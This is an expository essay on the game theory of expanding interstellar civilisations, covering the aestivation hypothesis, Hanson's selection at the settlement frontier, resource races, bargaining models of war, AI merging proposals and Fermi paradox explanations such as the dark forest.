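*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) raises a more basic objection about the physics. It argues that a civilisation doesn't have to release its waste heat into empty space. Erasing information uses up negentropy, the amount by which a system falls short of maximum disorder. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, whatever the temperature of space. For example, an engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasures and deposit the disorder in the cold object until the two reach the same temperature. The universe is full of such temperature differences, and a civilisation can use them now without giving up any later gain.

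Waiting would help only after a civilisation had run down all these differences and had nothing left to exploit except the contrast between its own lukewarm matter and the cooling sky. Bennett and colleagues give a formula for this case. The number of bits that the civilisation can erase is proportional to

r − 1 − ln r

where r is the temperature of its matter divided by the temperature of space. If its matter is 10 times as hot as space, this comes to 6.7. If it waits until its matter is 1,000 times as hot, it comes to 992, about 150 times as much. A civilisation that used up the difference continuously as space cooled would get almost nothing beyond the first 6.7, because its matter would never again be much warmer than its surroundings.

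The civilisation could postpone even this reason to wait by trapping some of today's background radiation in a large insulated container and using it as another store. It could repeat this as long as unclaimed matter remained to build containers from, so the cooling of space gives it an extra reason to take control of as much matter as possible. The result applies whether a civilisation wants to compute or to build galaxy-sized sculptures.

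Bennett and colleagues give good reason to expect that a unified civilisation that wants as much computation as possible would start work immediately. The earlier argument implies that the same civilisation would stay silent for a trillion years. The predictions differ only because of a disagreement about physics.

### The race at the frontier

The economist Robin Hanson assumes no singleton in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), which models a wave of settlers spreading out from a single origin. "Seeds" land at "oases" such as stars, grow into colonies and launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights over empty oases, so whoever lands first gets them. The model assumes that technology has stopped improving. Settlers' values vary or can change over time, and each colony is free to follow its own.

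Under these conditions, the settlers at the front will be the fastest ones, whatever the civilisation as a whole would have preferred. Anyone who stops to enjoy an oasis falls behind. If descendants tend to resemble their ancestors, the front will eventually consist almost entirely of settlers who behave as if only speed mattered. This is a selection effect, a pattern that arises because only those who behave in a certain way remain to be observed.

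The fastest strategy wastes almost all its seeds. Suppose that a colony takes 200 years to grow and then launches 1,000 seeds at half the speed of light, and that one seed in ten survives each 100 light-years of travel. If the settlers fly 100 light-years at a time, each colony produces 100 new ones. Each generation takes 200 years to grow and 200 to fly, so the frontier advances at a quarter of the speed of light. If they fly 300 light-years at a time, only one seed in a thousand survives, and each colony produces a single successor. But each generation now covers 300 light-years in 800 years, or 0.375 of the speed of light. After 40,000 years, the long-distance settlers are 5,000 light-years ahead. If they flew any further at a time, fewer than one seed per colony would survive on average, and they would die out.

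Hanson proves the general result that, at a stable leading edge, an average of one seed from each oasis survives to found a new colony. If more survived, some settlers could trade the surplus for speed and pull ahead. He also finds that settlers would value toughness very highly. If the risk per light-year is constant, doubling the toughness of a seed with a one-in-a-trillion chance of surviving raises that chance to one in a million, so a million tougher seeds are worth a trillion ordinary ones.

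Settlers who fall behind find more and more oases already occupied. They stay longer at each oasis they settle and accept worse ones. In his 2008 book chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson adds that they would become reckless. They would prefer a gamble between a very high speed and a very low one to a moderate speed, because only the high speed could bring them back to the front.

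The 1998 paper compares this process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick tree trunks mostly untouched. The wave uses up resources that support rapid growth and leaves those that take a long time to exploit, perhaps including most of the matter in stars. Hanson suggests that such a wave could have passed through our part of the galaxy long ago and missed the solar system. If so, astronomers might find a wall of frontier activity far away, and nearby some discarded waste and an unexpected shortage of fast-growth resources.

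### Prediction without unity

Division made a civilisation harder to predict in the earlier example of three factions voting on whether to expand, but in Hanson's model it makes the frontier easier to predict. Hanson points out that biologists can predict the rough outlines of life because living things compete with so little coordination. Similarly, we can predict the frontier without knowing what most settlers want if we know which of them will be in front.

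He contrasts this with a strong central government that keeps all the settlers alike for a million years. If those settlers wanted to expand slowly, the civilisation would expand slowly. To predict what such a civilisation will do, a modeller has to know what it wants or rely on instrumental convergence. A singleton with an unknown goal could therefore be less predictable than many competing settlers.

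The three factions make one joint decision, while each colony of settlers makes its own. A single vote also involves no selection. Hanson says his method needs enough variety among the settlers, enough stability in their "personalities" from one generation to the next, and enough generations for faster settlers to displace slower ones. He also assumes that the centre loses control of the distant frontier once growth at home slows.

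Hanson claims only that there is at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years. His method also can't be used to predict the settlers' art, languages or kinds of mind, or much about the regions that the wave leaves behind, which will eventually be most of the settled volume. Even a few settlers who stay put can fill these regions, and he thinks that their way of life would depend on details that are hard to foresee. Knowing a singleton's goal, by contrast, would help to predict what it did throughout its territory, not only at the edge.

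Competition might even produce unity on a smaller scale. A group of related colonies could agree to aim for different oases and to share the work of keeping outsiders away. Hanson calls such groups "threads", because each would occupy a long, thin volume stretching back from the frontier. Threads that cooperated better would gradually take over more of the frontier.

### How many generations would there be?

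Selection needs many generations, and the plan in *Eternity in six hours* would need only two or three. Armstrong and Sandberg would launch directly at every galaxy, and then from each galaxy at nearly every star in it. They contrast this with a frontier that creeps from star to star, as in the model where settlers use up resources as they go. With hops of 300 light-years, settlers would need more than 300 generations just to cross the Milky Way.

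The disagreement is mainly over how far a probe can travel. Hanson assumes that no probe can reliably cross a million light-years in one voyage, so the quickest way to go a long distance is to stop often. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that distance between galaxies mostly adds waiting time, and that a few dozen spare probes can guard against collisions. If they are right, slow and fast settlers would both finish before selection had much time to work. Values might still vary a lot between the first launches, and whoever launched the most successful probes would strongly influence the result. But that influence would depend more on who was rich and well organised at the start than on a long process of evolution.

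Copying errors also produce less variety in machines than in animals, because a probe can carry several copies of its instructions, compare them and correct any differences. Hanson's wave could still start with varied settlers, but fewer new variants would arise along the way for selection to act on.

### Could a civilisation with other goals keep up?

Settlers who care about more than speed may still be able to compete at a frontier that selects for speed. Suppose two neighbouring civilisations start expanding at the same time. One only wants to spread, while the other wants to fill its worlds with people who live rich and happy lives. The second can launch probes as fast as possible, exactly as the first does, and wait to create good lives until there is nothing left to claim.

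Its probes would have to carry extra instructions about what to do at the end. These might add very little to the astronomical maps, engineering designs and AI that any probe needs, and could simply be an order to obey later messages from home. If the addition slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling 10 billion light-years. Chance differences from collisions and the spacing of stars would be much larger.

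The expansion of space limits how far anyone can go, so the race ends before this handicap matters. If settlers could keep reaching new galaxies forever, even this handicap would eventually be decisive. The incentive to burn resources for speed also shrinks towards the end, because someone who settles one of the last available galaxies has nowhere further to send probes and may as well use the galaxy for something else.

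This strategy requires the second civilisation to behave like its rival for billions of years. Its settlers must not start enjoying their resources too soon, or forget why they were racing. A carefully programmed machine may manage this more easily than a human society. Hanson also accepts that settlers could stay competitive for a long time while occasionally setting aside a tiny share of resources at oases far behind the front. A simple goal of pure expansion may therefore give a civilisation very little advantage over one with richer goals, and an observer who saw only the frontier might not be able to tell the two apart.

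The second civilisation would still need enough internal unity to carry out its plan. If half its colonies stopped early to create good lives, the pure expanders would take the galaxies those colonies could have reached. The second civilisation would also lose much of its advantage if it had to spend most of its resources on defence, although conquering a settled system may take more resources than the attacker would gain.

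### Who wins a race?

Sandberg's settlement model includes a race between two groups from the same civilisation. If they start at the same time and can see each other's preparations, the richer group wins every target. It sends a probe of the same mass to each of the poorer group's destinations and uses its extra resources to make the probe faster. If the poorer group concentrates on a few targets, the richer one can do the same and still arrive first, though it may have to delay some of its other plans.

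Secrecy changes the result, because the richer group can't match a launch it doesn't know about. Sandberg expects each side to hide its plans and choose some targets at random. Dust also limits how fast a probe can safely travel. Once both groups reach that limit, extra wealth can't make probes faster, so they may send more of them instead, hoping the other side's will fail on the way.

A planner with no rivals can launch when the technology is ready. Suppose a probe available today would travel at half the speed of light and a later model at 80 per cent of it. A trip to a target 200 light-years away would take 400 years with the first probe and 250 with the second, so it is worth waiting up to 150 years for the better one. Over a billion light-years, it is worth waiting a year for a speed improvement of about one part in a billion. Equally rational rivals might also wait until technology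 stopped improving. But the poorer group would then lose the open race, so Sandberg thinks it might prefer to launch early and in secret.

A group that starts with more resources can still lose if it uses them badly. In one of Sandberg's examples, two groups want to reach a destination 200 light-years away. The first owns 80 per cent of a solar system's resources and launches at once, arriving after 240 years. If the second group also launched at once, it would take 361 years. Instead, it settles nearby systems, gathers their resources and uses them to launch a much faster probe, which arrives 214 years after the start. The second group wins only if it spends between 7 and 40 years gathering resources.

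Sandberg calls the first group's immediate launch a major strategic mistake, because the group could have claimed the nearby systems itself. A planner without competitors would also gather resources first if it wanted to arrive early, so in this respect an outside observer would see little difference between a well-run race and settlement planned by a singleton.

### How much would a race burn?

Hanson does not estimate in either paper what fraction of the available resources racing settlers would destroy. The title *Burning the Cosmic Commons* suggests that they would destroy most of them, but his picture of untouched tree trunks is compatible with a very small fraction. For example, settlers might use up most of the starlight given off during the race and still leave nearly everything. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a star radiates away less than 0.1 per cent of its mass over its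 entire life.

Faster launches alone probably wouldn't consume many resources either. Sandberg considers a Lorentz factor of 100 million, at which background radiation would become a serious obstacle. To launch probes that fast, settlers would have to harvest a region only 464 times as wide as the region needed for a factor of 2 (about 87 per cent of the speed of light). A solar system's resources are enough for the slower launch, so the larger region would still be tiny compared with the reachable universe.

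Small differences in speed could still matter to the racers. A probe travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light to the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, would arrive about 25,000 years after a light signal. At 99.9 per cent, it would arrive about 2,500 years after the signal, but each kilogram would need 3.5 times as much energy. A planner would hardly care about the difference, since both trips take about 2.5 million years, but it could decide which rival gets a galaxy. The racers would stop trying to go faster only when dust, radiation or engineering prevented it.

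Spending on numbers has no such natural limit. Suppose that two powers each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each wins a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total spending, perhaps because it sends more probes or more warships to each star. If the first power spends a and the second spends b, measured in galaxies, the first ends up with

0.5 − a + a/(a + b).

In equilibrium, each side spends 0.25 galaxies on the contest, half of what it has. They split the second galaxy equally and finish with 0.75 galaxies each. If they had agreed to an equal split without a contest, they would have finished with one galaxy each.

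The waste grows with the number of rivals. If ten powers each own a tenth of the first galaxy and compete under the same rule, each burns 90 per cent of its holdings. With n powers, the fraction burned is (n − 1)/n. In this model, the loss comes entirely from dividing the galaxy among rivals, so a singleton (n = 1) avoids it whatever its goals are.

How much the two powers waste depends heavily on how much extra spending helps. In the contest between them, a power that doubles its rival's spending wins two-thirds of the second galaxy. If it instead wins only about 52 per cent, because both sides can already reach every star at nearly the maximum speed and the first arrival is hard to dislodge, each power's equilibrium spending falls to about 5 per cent of its holdings. We should therefore expect little waste if long voyages take few resources and defences are strong, but much more if every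 new system is fought over. We don't know enough about mature technology to settle this, but the physics of speed gives no strong reason to think that most resources would be wasted.

Sandberg finds that fast settlement needs only a tiny share of the available resources, but warns that early conflict could lose a factor of 10³⁰ in value if it used up resources that would be worth far more in a colder universe. That figure comes from the aestivation argument, so if Bennett and colleagues are right, it is doubtful. They accept, however, that a civilisation could lose some future value by releasing waste heat into space while space is still warm, and a war would presumably release a lot of it.

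Sandberg suggests that settlers would need good ground rules to avoid these losses, and would need them before they moved too far apart to enforce new ones. The rules wouldn't have to give everyone the same goal. A reliable division of the unclaimed galaxies would remove the contest between the two powers, even if one planned to fill its share with happy people and the other with paperclips. A singleton, as Bostrom defines it, has the power to allocate territory, so it could prevent the race while leaving its members free to disagree about almost everything else.

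## What happens when two unified civilisations meet?

If two civilisations keep spreading as spheres, as in Sandberg's 2021 talk on game theory with aliens, they will eventually meet unless they start too far apart. The spheres first touch at a single point, and the border grows outwards from there. Its shape depends on when each civilisation started and how fast it spreads.

If both civilisations start at the same time and spread at the same speed, the border is a flat plane halfway between their homes. If one starts earlier, the border lies closer to the later one's home and curves around it. A difference in speed has a larger effect. Suppose the homes are 1 billion light-years apart, and one civilisation spreads at 90 per cent of the speed of light and the other at 60 per cent. The border is then 400 million light-years from the slower civilisation's home on the side facing the faster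 one, and 2 billion light-years from it on the far side, so the faster civilisation completely surrounds the slower one. This ignores the expansion of space, which might stop them spreading before the border closes.

Such large differences in speed may be rare. The website Centauri Dreams describes models by S. Jay Olson in which all civilisations spread at similar speeds, because the same physics limits their rockets. In that case the starting date matters more. At nearly the speed of light, a head start of 100 million years moves the nearest part of the border by 50 million light-years.

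The distance to the nearest neighbour depends on how common intelligent life is. Sandberg puts the average distance at about 550 million light-years if civilisations are scattered at random, with an average of one per cube 1 billion light-years on a side. He advises a civilisation that knows the typical spacing to concentrate on galaxies about one spacing away. There are relatively few galaxies closer than that, and other civilisations will probably have claimed the more distant ones before its probes arrive.

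### Trade across the border

Sandberg thinks neighbours would trade information or services rather than raw materials, because shipping materials would use up the wealth the trade created. Even with perfect engines, launching a tonne of matter at 80 per cent of the speed of light takes the energy contained in two-thirds of a tonne of matter. Slow shipping takes far less energy, but at 1 per cent of the speed of light a cargo would need 100 million years to travel a million light-years. The buyer could usually find similar matter closer to home, since the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales.

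A design or a scientific result can travel by radio at the speed of light, so trade in information could spread faster than settlers do, and political borders wouldn't stop it.

A civilisation that trades information can't take it back if the other side sends nothing in return. Suppose two civilisations have capitals 2 million light-years apart, and each has a design the other wants. Whoever sends first must wait 4 million years to find out whether the other will send its design. They could both send at once, but each would then be tempted to send rubbish. Sending the designs in small pieces would limit the loss from cheating, though it would take much longer if each side waited for a reply before sending the next piece.

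### When would an attack pay?

Sandberg lists several things that might prevent war at a border. One is a flat border between civilisations with nearly equal technology, where neither side has surrounded the other or can expect an easy victory.

Defenders may also have an advantage. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sandberg said that the balance between attack and defence varies with distance. In Earth orbit everything is close together, so lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous. A missile fired at Mars takes months to arrive, which gives its targets time to move. Better engines might later make a whole solar system easy to attack again, while a war across a galaxy might take too long to set up. On the largest scales the expansion of space separates the combatants, and he expects defence to dominate. He considers all this very uncertain.

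His argument for defence relies on the targets being able to move. An attacker could throw an asteroid at nearly the speed of light, giving the victims almost no warning. It could also cover a Dyson swarm with lasers and boil planets many light-years away. Planets are easy targets because their orbits are predictable, but a free-flying habitat can change course. At a distance of 10 light-years, the attacker sees the habitat as it was 10 years ago, and the beam takes another 10 years to arrive. If the habitat has changed its speed by one metre per second, it could be more than 600,000 kilometres from where the attacker expects it, further than the Moon is from the Earth.

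However, stars can't dodge attacks, so a civilisation might find it easy to keep its people alive but much harder to keep its territory. Sandberg also points out that an attacker who knows more about a target needs less energy to harm it, so he worries more about computer viruses and persuasive ideas than about explosions. A civilisation run by identical copies of a single mind could be very vulnerable to such weapons, since whatever worked on one copy would probably work on the rest.

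Defenders who can't hold their territory could still destroy what the invader came for. This scorched-earth tactic is the basis for Sandberg's assumption, mentioned earlier, that claimed resources are safe. The destruction has to be thorough, because if taking a star system uses up resources worth 5 per cent of the system's value, an invader who finds 6 per cent left still gains.

A defender that is about to lose everything anyway loses nothing more by burning the system, so its threat to do so is credible. An invader could respond by offering to let the defender keep a tenth of the system if it surrenders the system intact. A unified civilisation could commit in advance to refusing, for example by installing machines that destroy the resources automatically. If each system made its own decision, some would probably accept the offer, which would make invasion more attractive.

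Mutual destruction is a less promising deterrent. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each have destroyed the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, so neither could gain by attacking. Sandberg says this doesn't work on large enough scales. A civilisation spread over millions of galaxies has no small set of targets whose loss would destroy it, and the retaliation might take millions of years to arrive. The worst weapon he considers is vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a region of space collapses into a lower-energy state and the collapse spreads outwards, destroying everything it reaches. Even this would leave survivors, because in an expanding universe it could never reach everything.

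### The bargaining model of war

Even if attacking would be better than getting nothing, two rational civilisations might avoid a war by agreeing on a division that reflects the war's likely result. The political scientist Fearon (1995) set out a simple model of this in *Rationalist Explanations for War*.

Civilisations A and B both claim territory worth 100. If they fight, A wins everything with probability 0.6, B wins everything with probability 0.4, and the war costs each side 10. Their expected gains from war are

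A: 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50

B: 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30.

A will accept any share above 50, and B will accept any division that leaves it more than 30. Any share for A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both of them than war. More generally, if A wins with probability p and the war costs the two sides a and b, measured as fractions of the prize, both prefer any share x for A that satisfies

p − a < x < p + b.

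The width of this range is a + b, the total losses both sides would suffer from a war. Smaller losses leave less room for a deal, but some room remains as long as fighting causes any loss at all. The stronger side gets more even without a war, because the division depends on who would win one.

The result requires that the prize can be divided and that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, which is true of a civilisation with resource-linear utility. It also treats each side as a single agent. Fearon notes that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate name for his subject, though cumbersome. His model therefore shows how far unity can help keep the peace. It remains to explain why two unified, rational sides would ever fight when a deal would leave both better off.

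### Secrets and bluffs

Fearon's first answer is private information. Suppose A thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, while B puts its own chance at 60 per cent. A will then insist on at least 70 and B on at least 50, which adds up to more than the whole prize. In this example, no deal is acceptable to both if their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 120 per cent.

Rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so each side must know something that the other doesn't. They could try to settle the matter by talking, but each wants the other to overestimate its strength, so neither can simply take the other's word. A side may be able to prove its strength, but doing so can destroy its advantage.

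Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were confident of winning and refused to compromise. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately, partly because it had excellent intelligence about Russian weaknesses. If the Russians had known this, they might have offered better terms. But they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have spoiled its plan by explaining it.

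At technological maturity, both sides would know roughly what the best possible weapons can do. But each might still not know how many weapons the other has, where they are, or how much the other cares about the territory. News from deep inside a neighbour's territory would also be millions of years old.

However, mature civilisations might make fewer honest mistakes than we do. When an opponent in a crisis is stubborn, rational leaders should often conclude that they are less likely to win, but Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders did so. He suggests that human limits in handling complicated problems may explain more disagreements about strength than secrets do. A superintelligence should suffer less from such limits.

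### Promises that nobody can enforce

Even if both sides agree about the odds, they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers with no sheriff to protect them. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can safely turn around.

A large first-strike advantage can leave no division that both sides prefer to war. Suppose that A and B are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. A has a 75 per cent chance of winning if it attacks first, but only a 45 per cent chance if B does. A can then expect 65 from a surprise attack and B can expect 45, so A won't accept less than 65 and B won't let A have more than 55. Fearon doubts that this problem has often caused wars by itself, since states usually live in peace for years with the same weapons before they fight.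 He thinks it more often narrows the range of possible deals and makes other problems worse. It matters less when defenders have a greater advantage.

A shift in power can also cause a war. Suppose that the territory yields 100 in each of ten eras, and that A's chance of winning a war will rise from 60 to 90 per cent after the first era. If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 × 1,000 − 10 = 390. If it waits, A can give it at most 100 in the first era. After that, B can expect only 0.1 × 900 − 10 = 80 from a war, and A will have no reason to offer it more. Waiting therefore brings B at most 180, so it attacks. Both sides would do better if A gave B 40 in every era, but nothing would make A keep doing so once it had grown stronger.

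B fights because it expects a bad peace, even if it doesn't think A is greedy or likely to attack. Fearon sees some of this reasoning in Germany's willingness to risk war in 1914, when its leaders feared the growth of Russian power. In space, the most dangerous time might be when a large old civilisation meets a smaller one that is still growing quickly. Between two mature civilisations with no unclaimed territory left, the balance of power should change slowly.

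Territory can be a source of power, so a civilisation that gives up some stars may make its neighbour strong enough to demand more. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because its leaders feared that Stalin would use them to press for further concessions. But Fearon adds that this problem causes war only if even the smallest possible transfer changes the balance of power sharply. A galaxy contains more than a hundred billion stars, so very small transfers are possible.

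### Prizes that nobody can divide

A prize that can't be divided could also lead to war, though Fearon finds this explanation less convincing. The parties can usually offer something else in return, take turns, or draw lots. He mentions Mafia families that used lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

In our example, a lottery that gives A a 60 per cent chance of the whole prize is worth 60 to A and 40 to B. Both prefer it to war. But if B loses the draw, it has a reason to fight, because a war is still worth 30 to it and accepting the result leaves it with nothing. Powell (2006) likewise concludes that both sides prefer some deals to war even when the prize is indivisible, and that the real difficulty is getting them to keep their word.

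Another political scientist, Slantchev (2005), adds the costs of peace in *The Causes of War*. Suppose that A and B must each spend 12 on guarding the border during peace, but could stop after a decisive war. A would then need a share of at least 62 to prefer peace, while B would refuse to give it more than 58. Two civilisations that have to watch each other for a trillion years might face this problem, unless defence takes very few resources.

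Two perfectly unified civilisations could still go to war because of private information, unenforceable promises or the cost of guarding a border. Unity would remove many disputes about indivisible prizes, which Fearon thinks usually come from domestic politics rather than from the prize itself. For example, princes once bought, sold and divided land quite freely, but nationalism later made this much harder. A single ruler for both civilisations could enforce their promises, but the two would then form one singleton.

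### A faction that prefers war

Unity also removes a cause of war that Fearon deliberately sets aside, namely that the people who start a war may not be the ones who bear its losses. Suppose A and B have agreed on a division of 60 to 40. B as a whole expects only 30 from war, so it should keep the peace.

But one faction in B controls the border fleet. It receives 5 of B's 40 in peacetime. If B won a war, the faction would get 30, and if B lost, it would get nothing. It would bear only 2 of the 10 that the war costs B. Its expected gain from war is therefore

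0.4 × 30 − 2 = 10,

which is twice what it gets from peace.

| | Peace | War (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 50 |
| B's war faction | 5 | 10 |
| Everyone else in B | 35 | 20 |
| B in total | 40 | 30 |

If the faction can start a war by itself, the treaty is in danger even though it benefits both civilisations. A treaty more generous to B may not help. If the faction always receives an eighth of whatever B holds, B would need more than 80 before the faction preferred peace. That would leave A with less than 20, and A would rather fight than accept so little.

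The rest of B could persuade the faction to accept peace by raising its share from 5 to 11. Everyone else would still have 29, well above the 20 they expect from war. But the faction could keep its fleet and demand more later, and if it gave up the fleet first, the others could take back the extra share. This is the same commitment problem that exists between the two civilisations. A could also give resources to the faction directly, though this would encourage other factions in B to acquire fleets.

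A treaty with a divided civilisation has to satisfy everyone who can break it, or include some way to restrain them. Suppose a faction in civilisation B raids one of civilisation A's star systems. If A excuses raids that B's government says it didn't order, the government can order raids and blame the faction. If A never excuses them, the faction can start a war whenever it likes. Distance makes this worse. Sandberg notes in his interview with 80,000 Hours that one side of an intergalactic civilisation might not learn for a billion years what deals the other side had made with aliens, and that the two sides' deals might contradict each other.

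Division can sometimes help keep the peace. If several factions have to approve a war, the border fleet can't start one alone. A divided state can also make its threats more believable. As Fearon explains, rivals tend to ignore a warning that could be dropped without consequence, but a leader who would lose support at home by backing down has more to lose from bluffing. A perfectly unified civilisation has no voters to disappoint, so it would have to prove its resolve some other way, perhaps by moving its forces.

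### Could they merge?

If both civilisations are run by superintelligences, they might be able to avoid the problem by becoming one agent. *trade or merge?* (Dai 2008), a message to a mailing list about AI, compares them to two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each keeps secrets. Companies that merge avoid some of these difficulties, but their managers and staff may pursue their own interests instead of the company's.

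Two AIs could build a third AI that maximises a weighted sum of their utility functions, as in Harsanyi's theorem. They would then give it all their information and property. The new AI would have no private interests, and neither of the original AIs would be left with an army. Dai suggests that any society of AIs might voluntarily become a singleton in this way.

The weights don't necessarily match the share of resources each goal receives. Suppose A wants paperclips, B wants staples, and a tonne of matter makes the same number of either. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the successor will make only paperclips, because every tonne used for them adds more to the total. B would get nothing, and would have done better to fight. If the weights are equal, every division of the matter gives the same total, so A and B could add a rule that 60 per cent goes to paperclips. Or they could draw lots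 for which goal the successor adopts. The loser couldn't go back to war if it had already handed over its fleet.

The parties also have to decide what to do if their beliefs differ. Dai proposed averaging the beliefs as well as the goals. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) proves that a Pareto optimal successor must instead judge how well a plan serves each party using that party's own beliefs, and give more weight over time to whichever party better predicts what the successor observes. Pareto optimal here means that no other plan would be better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs. Suppose that the weights start out equal, and that A gave an 80 per cent chance to something the successor later observes, while B gave it 40 per cent. A's weight then becomes twice B's. In effect, the two have made a bet that each expected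 to win. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) shows that the weights stay fixed if the parties have the same beliefs.

Both sides would have to check that the successor will pursue the agreed goal. Dai thinks this is much easier than checking what program an existing AI is running, because both can watch the construction from the beginning. They would also have to check that neither had kept anything back, which is hard across a galaxy, especially if one of them has hidden probes. Handing over property in small steps would reduce the risk.

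Dai also considers minds that can't merge but can rewrite their own goals. They could all adopt the same combined goal, with a trusted third party to check that everyone has done so. He points out that this might stop working when only two are left, because nobody remains to act as the third party. Two civilisations that meet in otherwise empty space would be in this position.

The proposal assumes that each AI has a utility function it can state. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, a short forum post, objects that AIs may not have explicit utility functions, and that without them they could merge their goals no more easily than humans can. It compares two AIs reading each other's code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. The objection is strong for AIs like today's but weaker for civilisations with millions of years to study their own minds.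 They could design a successor that is easy to inspect, though each would still have to work out what it wanted the successor to do.

Merging also requires each agent to have full control over itself and its civilisation's resources. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that doesn't. A superintelligence that answers to a parliament couldn't give away its civilisation's property without the parliament's consent. The two sides would also still have to bargain over how much weight each one's goal gets in the merged agent, so each would have a reason to exaggerate its strength or build more weapons beforehand.

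### Goals that resist compromise

So far, A and B have each wanted territory for their own purposes and have been indifferent to what the other does with its share. Some civilisations might instead want their neighbours to stop doing something. Sandberg's example is a radical negative utilitarian civilisation, which cares only about reducing suffering. It would want to take away the resources of any neighbour whose way of life causes some suffering, even if the neighbour insisted that life there was good on average. He thinks such civilisations "would make very bad neighbours".

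A scorched-earth defence wouldn't deter an attacker that wants to end suffering. If the defender burned its own star systems, the attacker would get what it wanted, since empty systems contain no suffering. This is the exception Sandberg allows to his rule that invading a claimed system is irrational.

Even so, a bargain may be possible. Suppose B carries out the hated activity on 100 worlds, and A's only aim is to stop it on as many as possible. If the odds and costs of war are the same as before, A will accept any deal that stops it on more than 50 worlds, and B will accept any deal that stops it on fewer than 70. B might do better still by changing the activity so that it causes no suffering, which could satisfy A without B giving up any worlds.

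The difficulty is much greater if A regards the activity as intolerable anywhere, so that stopping it on 99 worlds is no better than stopping it on none. The prize is then indivisible, but A could still offer B some of its own territory in exchange for a complete ban. If A cares about nothing else, it might give up a great deal. But a civilisation known to give up territory for such bans gives other neighbours a reason to start the activity, or to threaten to.

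## What do theories of hidden or hostile aliens assume about unity?

The Fermi paradox goes back to 1950, when the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where all the aliens were. The galaxy is old enough for even slow probes to have crossed it many times. Perhaps nobody else is there. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows that, given how little we know about the origins of life and intelligence, it would not be surprising if we were alone in the observable universe. Other answers assume that many civilisations exist but something keeps them quiet. They might all hide or stay at home, or someone might destroy any that make themselves known.

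### One exception is enough

In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart pointed out that many of these answers work only if they hold for every species in every period. If the inhabitants of a planet near the star Vega had no interest in space travel in 600,000 BC, that would explain why they didn't visit us then. But their descendants a thousand years later might have felt differently, and so might the inhabitants of any other planet. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright and colleagues, 2014) uses the term "monocultural fallacy" for the mistake of applying one culture's possible habits to the whole galaxy.

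The objection also applies within each civilisation. If most of a species wants to stay home but one sect wants to explore, the sect may eventually launch probes by itself.

Suppose there are 1,000 civilisations, each with 100 independent factions, and we would notice if any faction broke the silence. For an even chance of total silence, each faction's chance of breaking it can be at most about 0.0007 per cent. If every civilisation is a singleton, this limit rises a hundredfold to about 0.07 per cent, but each singleton must still be more than 99.9 per cent likely to stay silent. If each singleton had a 1 per cent chance of breaking the silence, we should expect ten to do so.

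A singleton would prevent dissent within a civilisation, but different civilisations could still choose differently. In their aestivation hypothesis, Sandberg and colleagues treat good coordination within a civilisation and the decision to lie dormant as separate assumptions. Civilisations with different goals might still all lie dormant if the same physics gave each of them a good reason to.

The first civilisation might also make the others conform. According to the zoo hypothesis, aliens deliberately leave us alone, which requires every civilisation to obey the same rule. Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, tested whether each civilisation could pass a common culture to the next. If a civilisation arises 10,000 years after its predecessor and 30,000 light-years away, it will develop before any message can reach it,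 and the chain of shared culture breaks. The chain broke in all 30 simulated histories of a galaxy with few civilisations.

Forgan thinks one very long-lived early civilisation could still impose its culture on all the others, though he considers this unlikely. A stable singleton might last long enough to do it. In the simpler of his two models, the first civilisation sometimes had the galaxy to itself for as long as 2 billion years, while ships travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years. The singleton could then police all later civilisations, and the zoo hypothesis would need only one unified civilisation instead of thousands that happened to agree.

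### The dark forest argument

Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) gives civilisations a reason to stay silent even if they have little in common. Liu compares the universe to a forest at night, full of armed hunters. Each civilisation wants above all to survive, but it can't tell whether a distant neighbour is friendly, and it can't ask without revealing its own position. A weak neighbour might also become dangerous in less time than a message takes to arrive. Liu assumes an advanced civilisation can destroy another with a single anonymous strike.

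The victim might have almost no warning. In an example from *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025), the light from an approaching vessel arrives 0.15 seconds before the vessel does.

We can write the argument as a game. Civilisation A has found civilisation B, which hasn't found A. A can reveal itself, hide or strike. Let A's survival be worth 100, and suppose that:

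- If A reveals itself, there is an 80 per cent chance that B is friendly, in which case trade is worth another 10. Otherwise B destroys A. The expected value is 0.8 × 110 = 88.
- If A hides, there is a 5 per cent chance that B eventually finds and destroys it. The expected value is 95.
- If A strikes, it certainly destroys B, using resources worth 1. The value is 99.

A therefore strikes, even though B is probably friendly. If everyone reasons like this, civilisations that reveal themselves die and the rest keep quiet.

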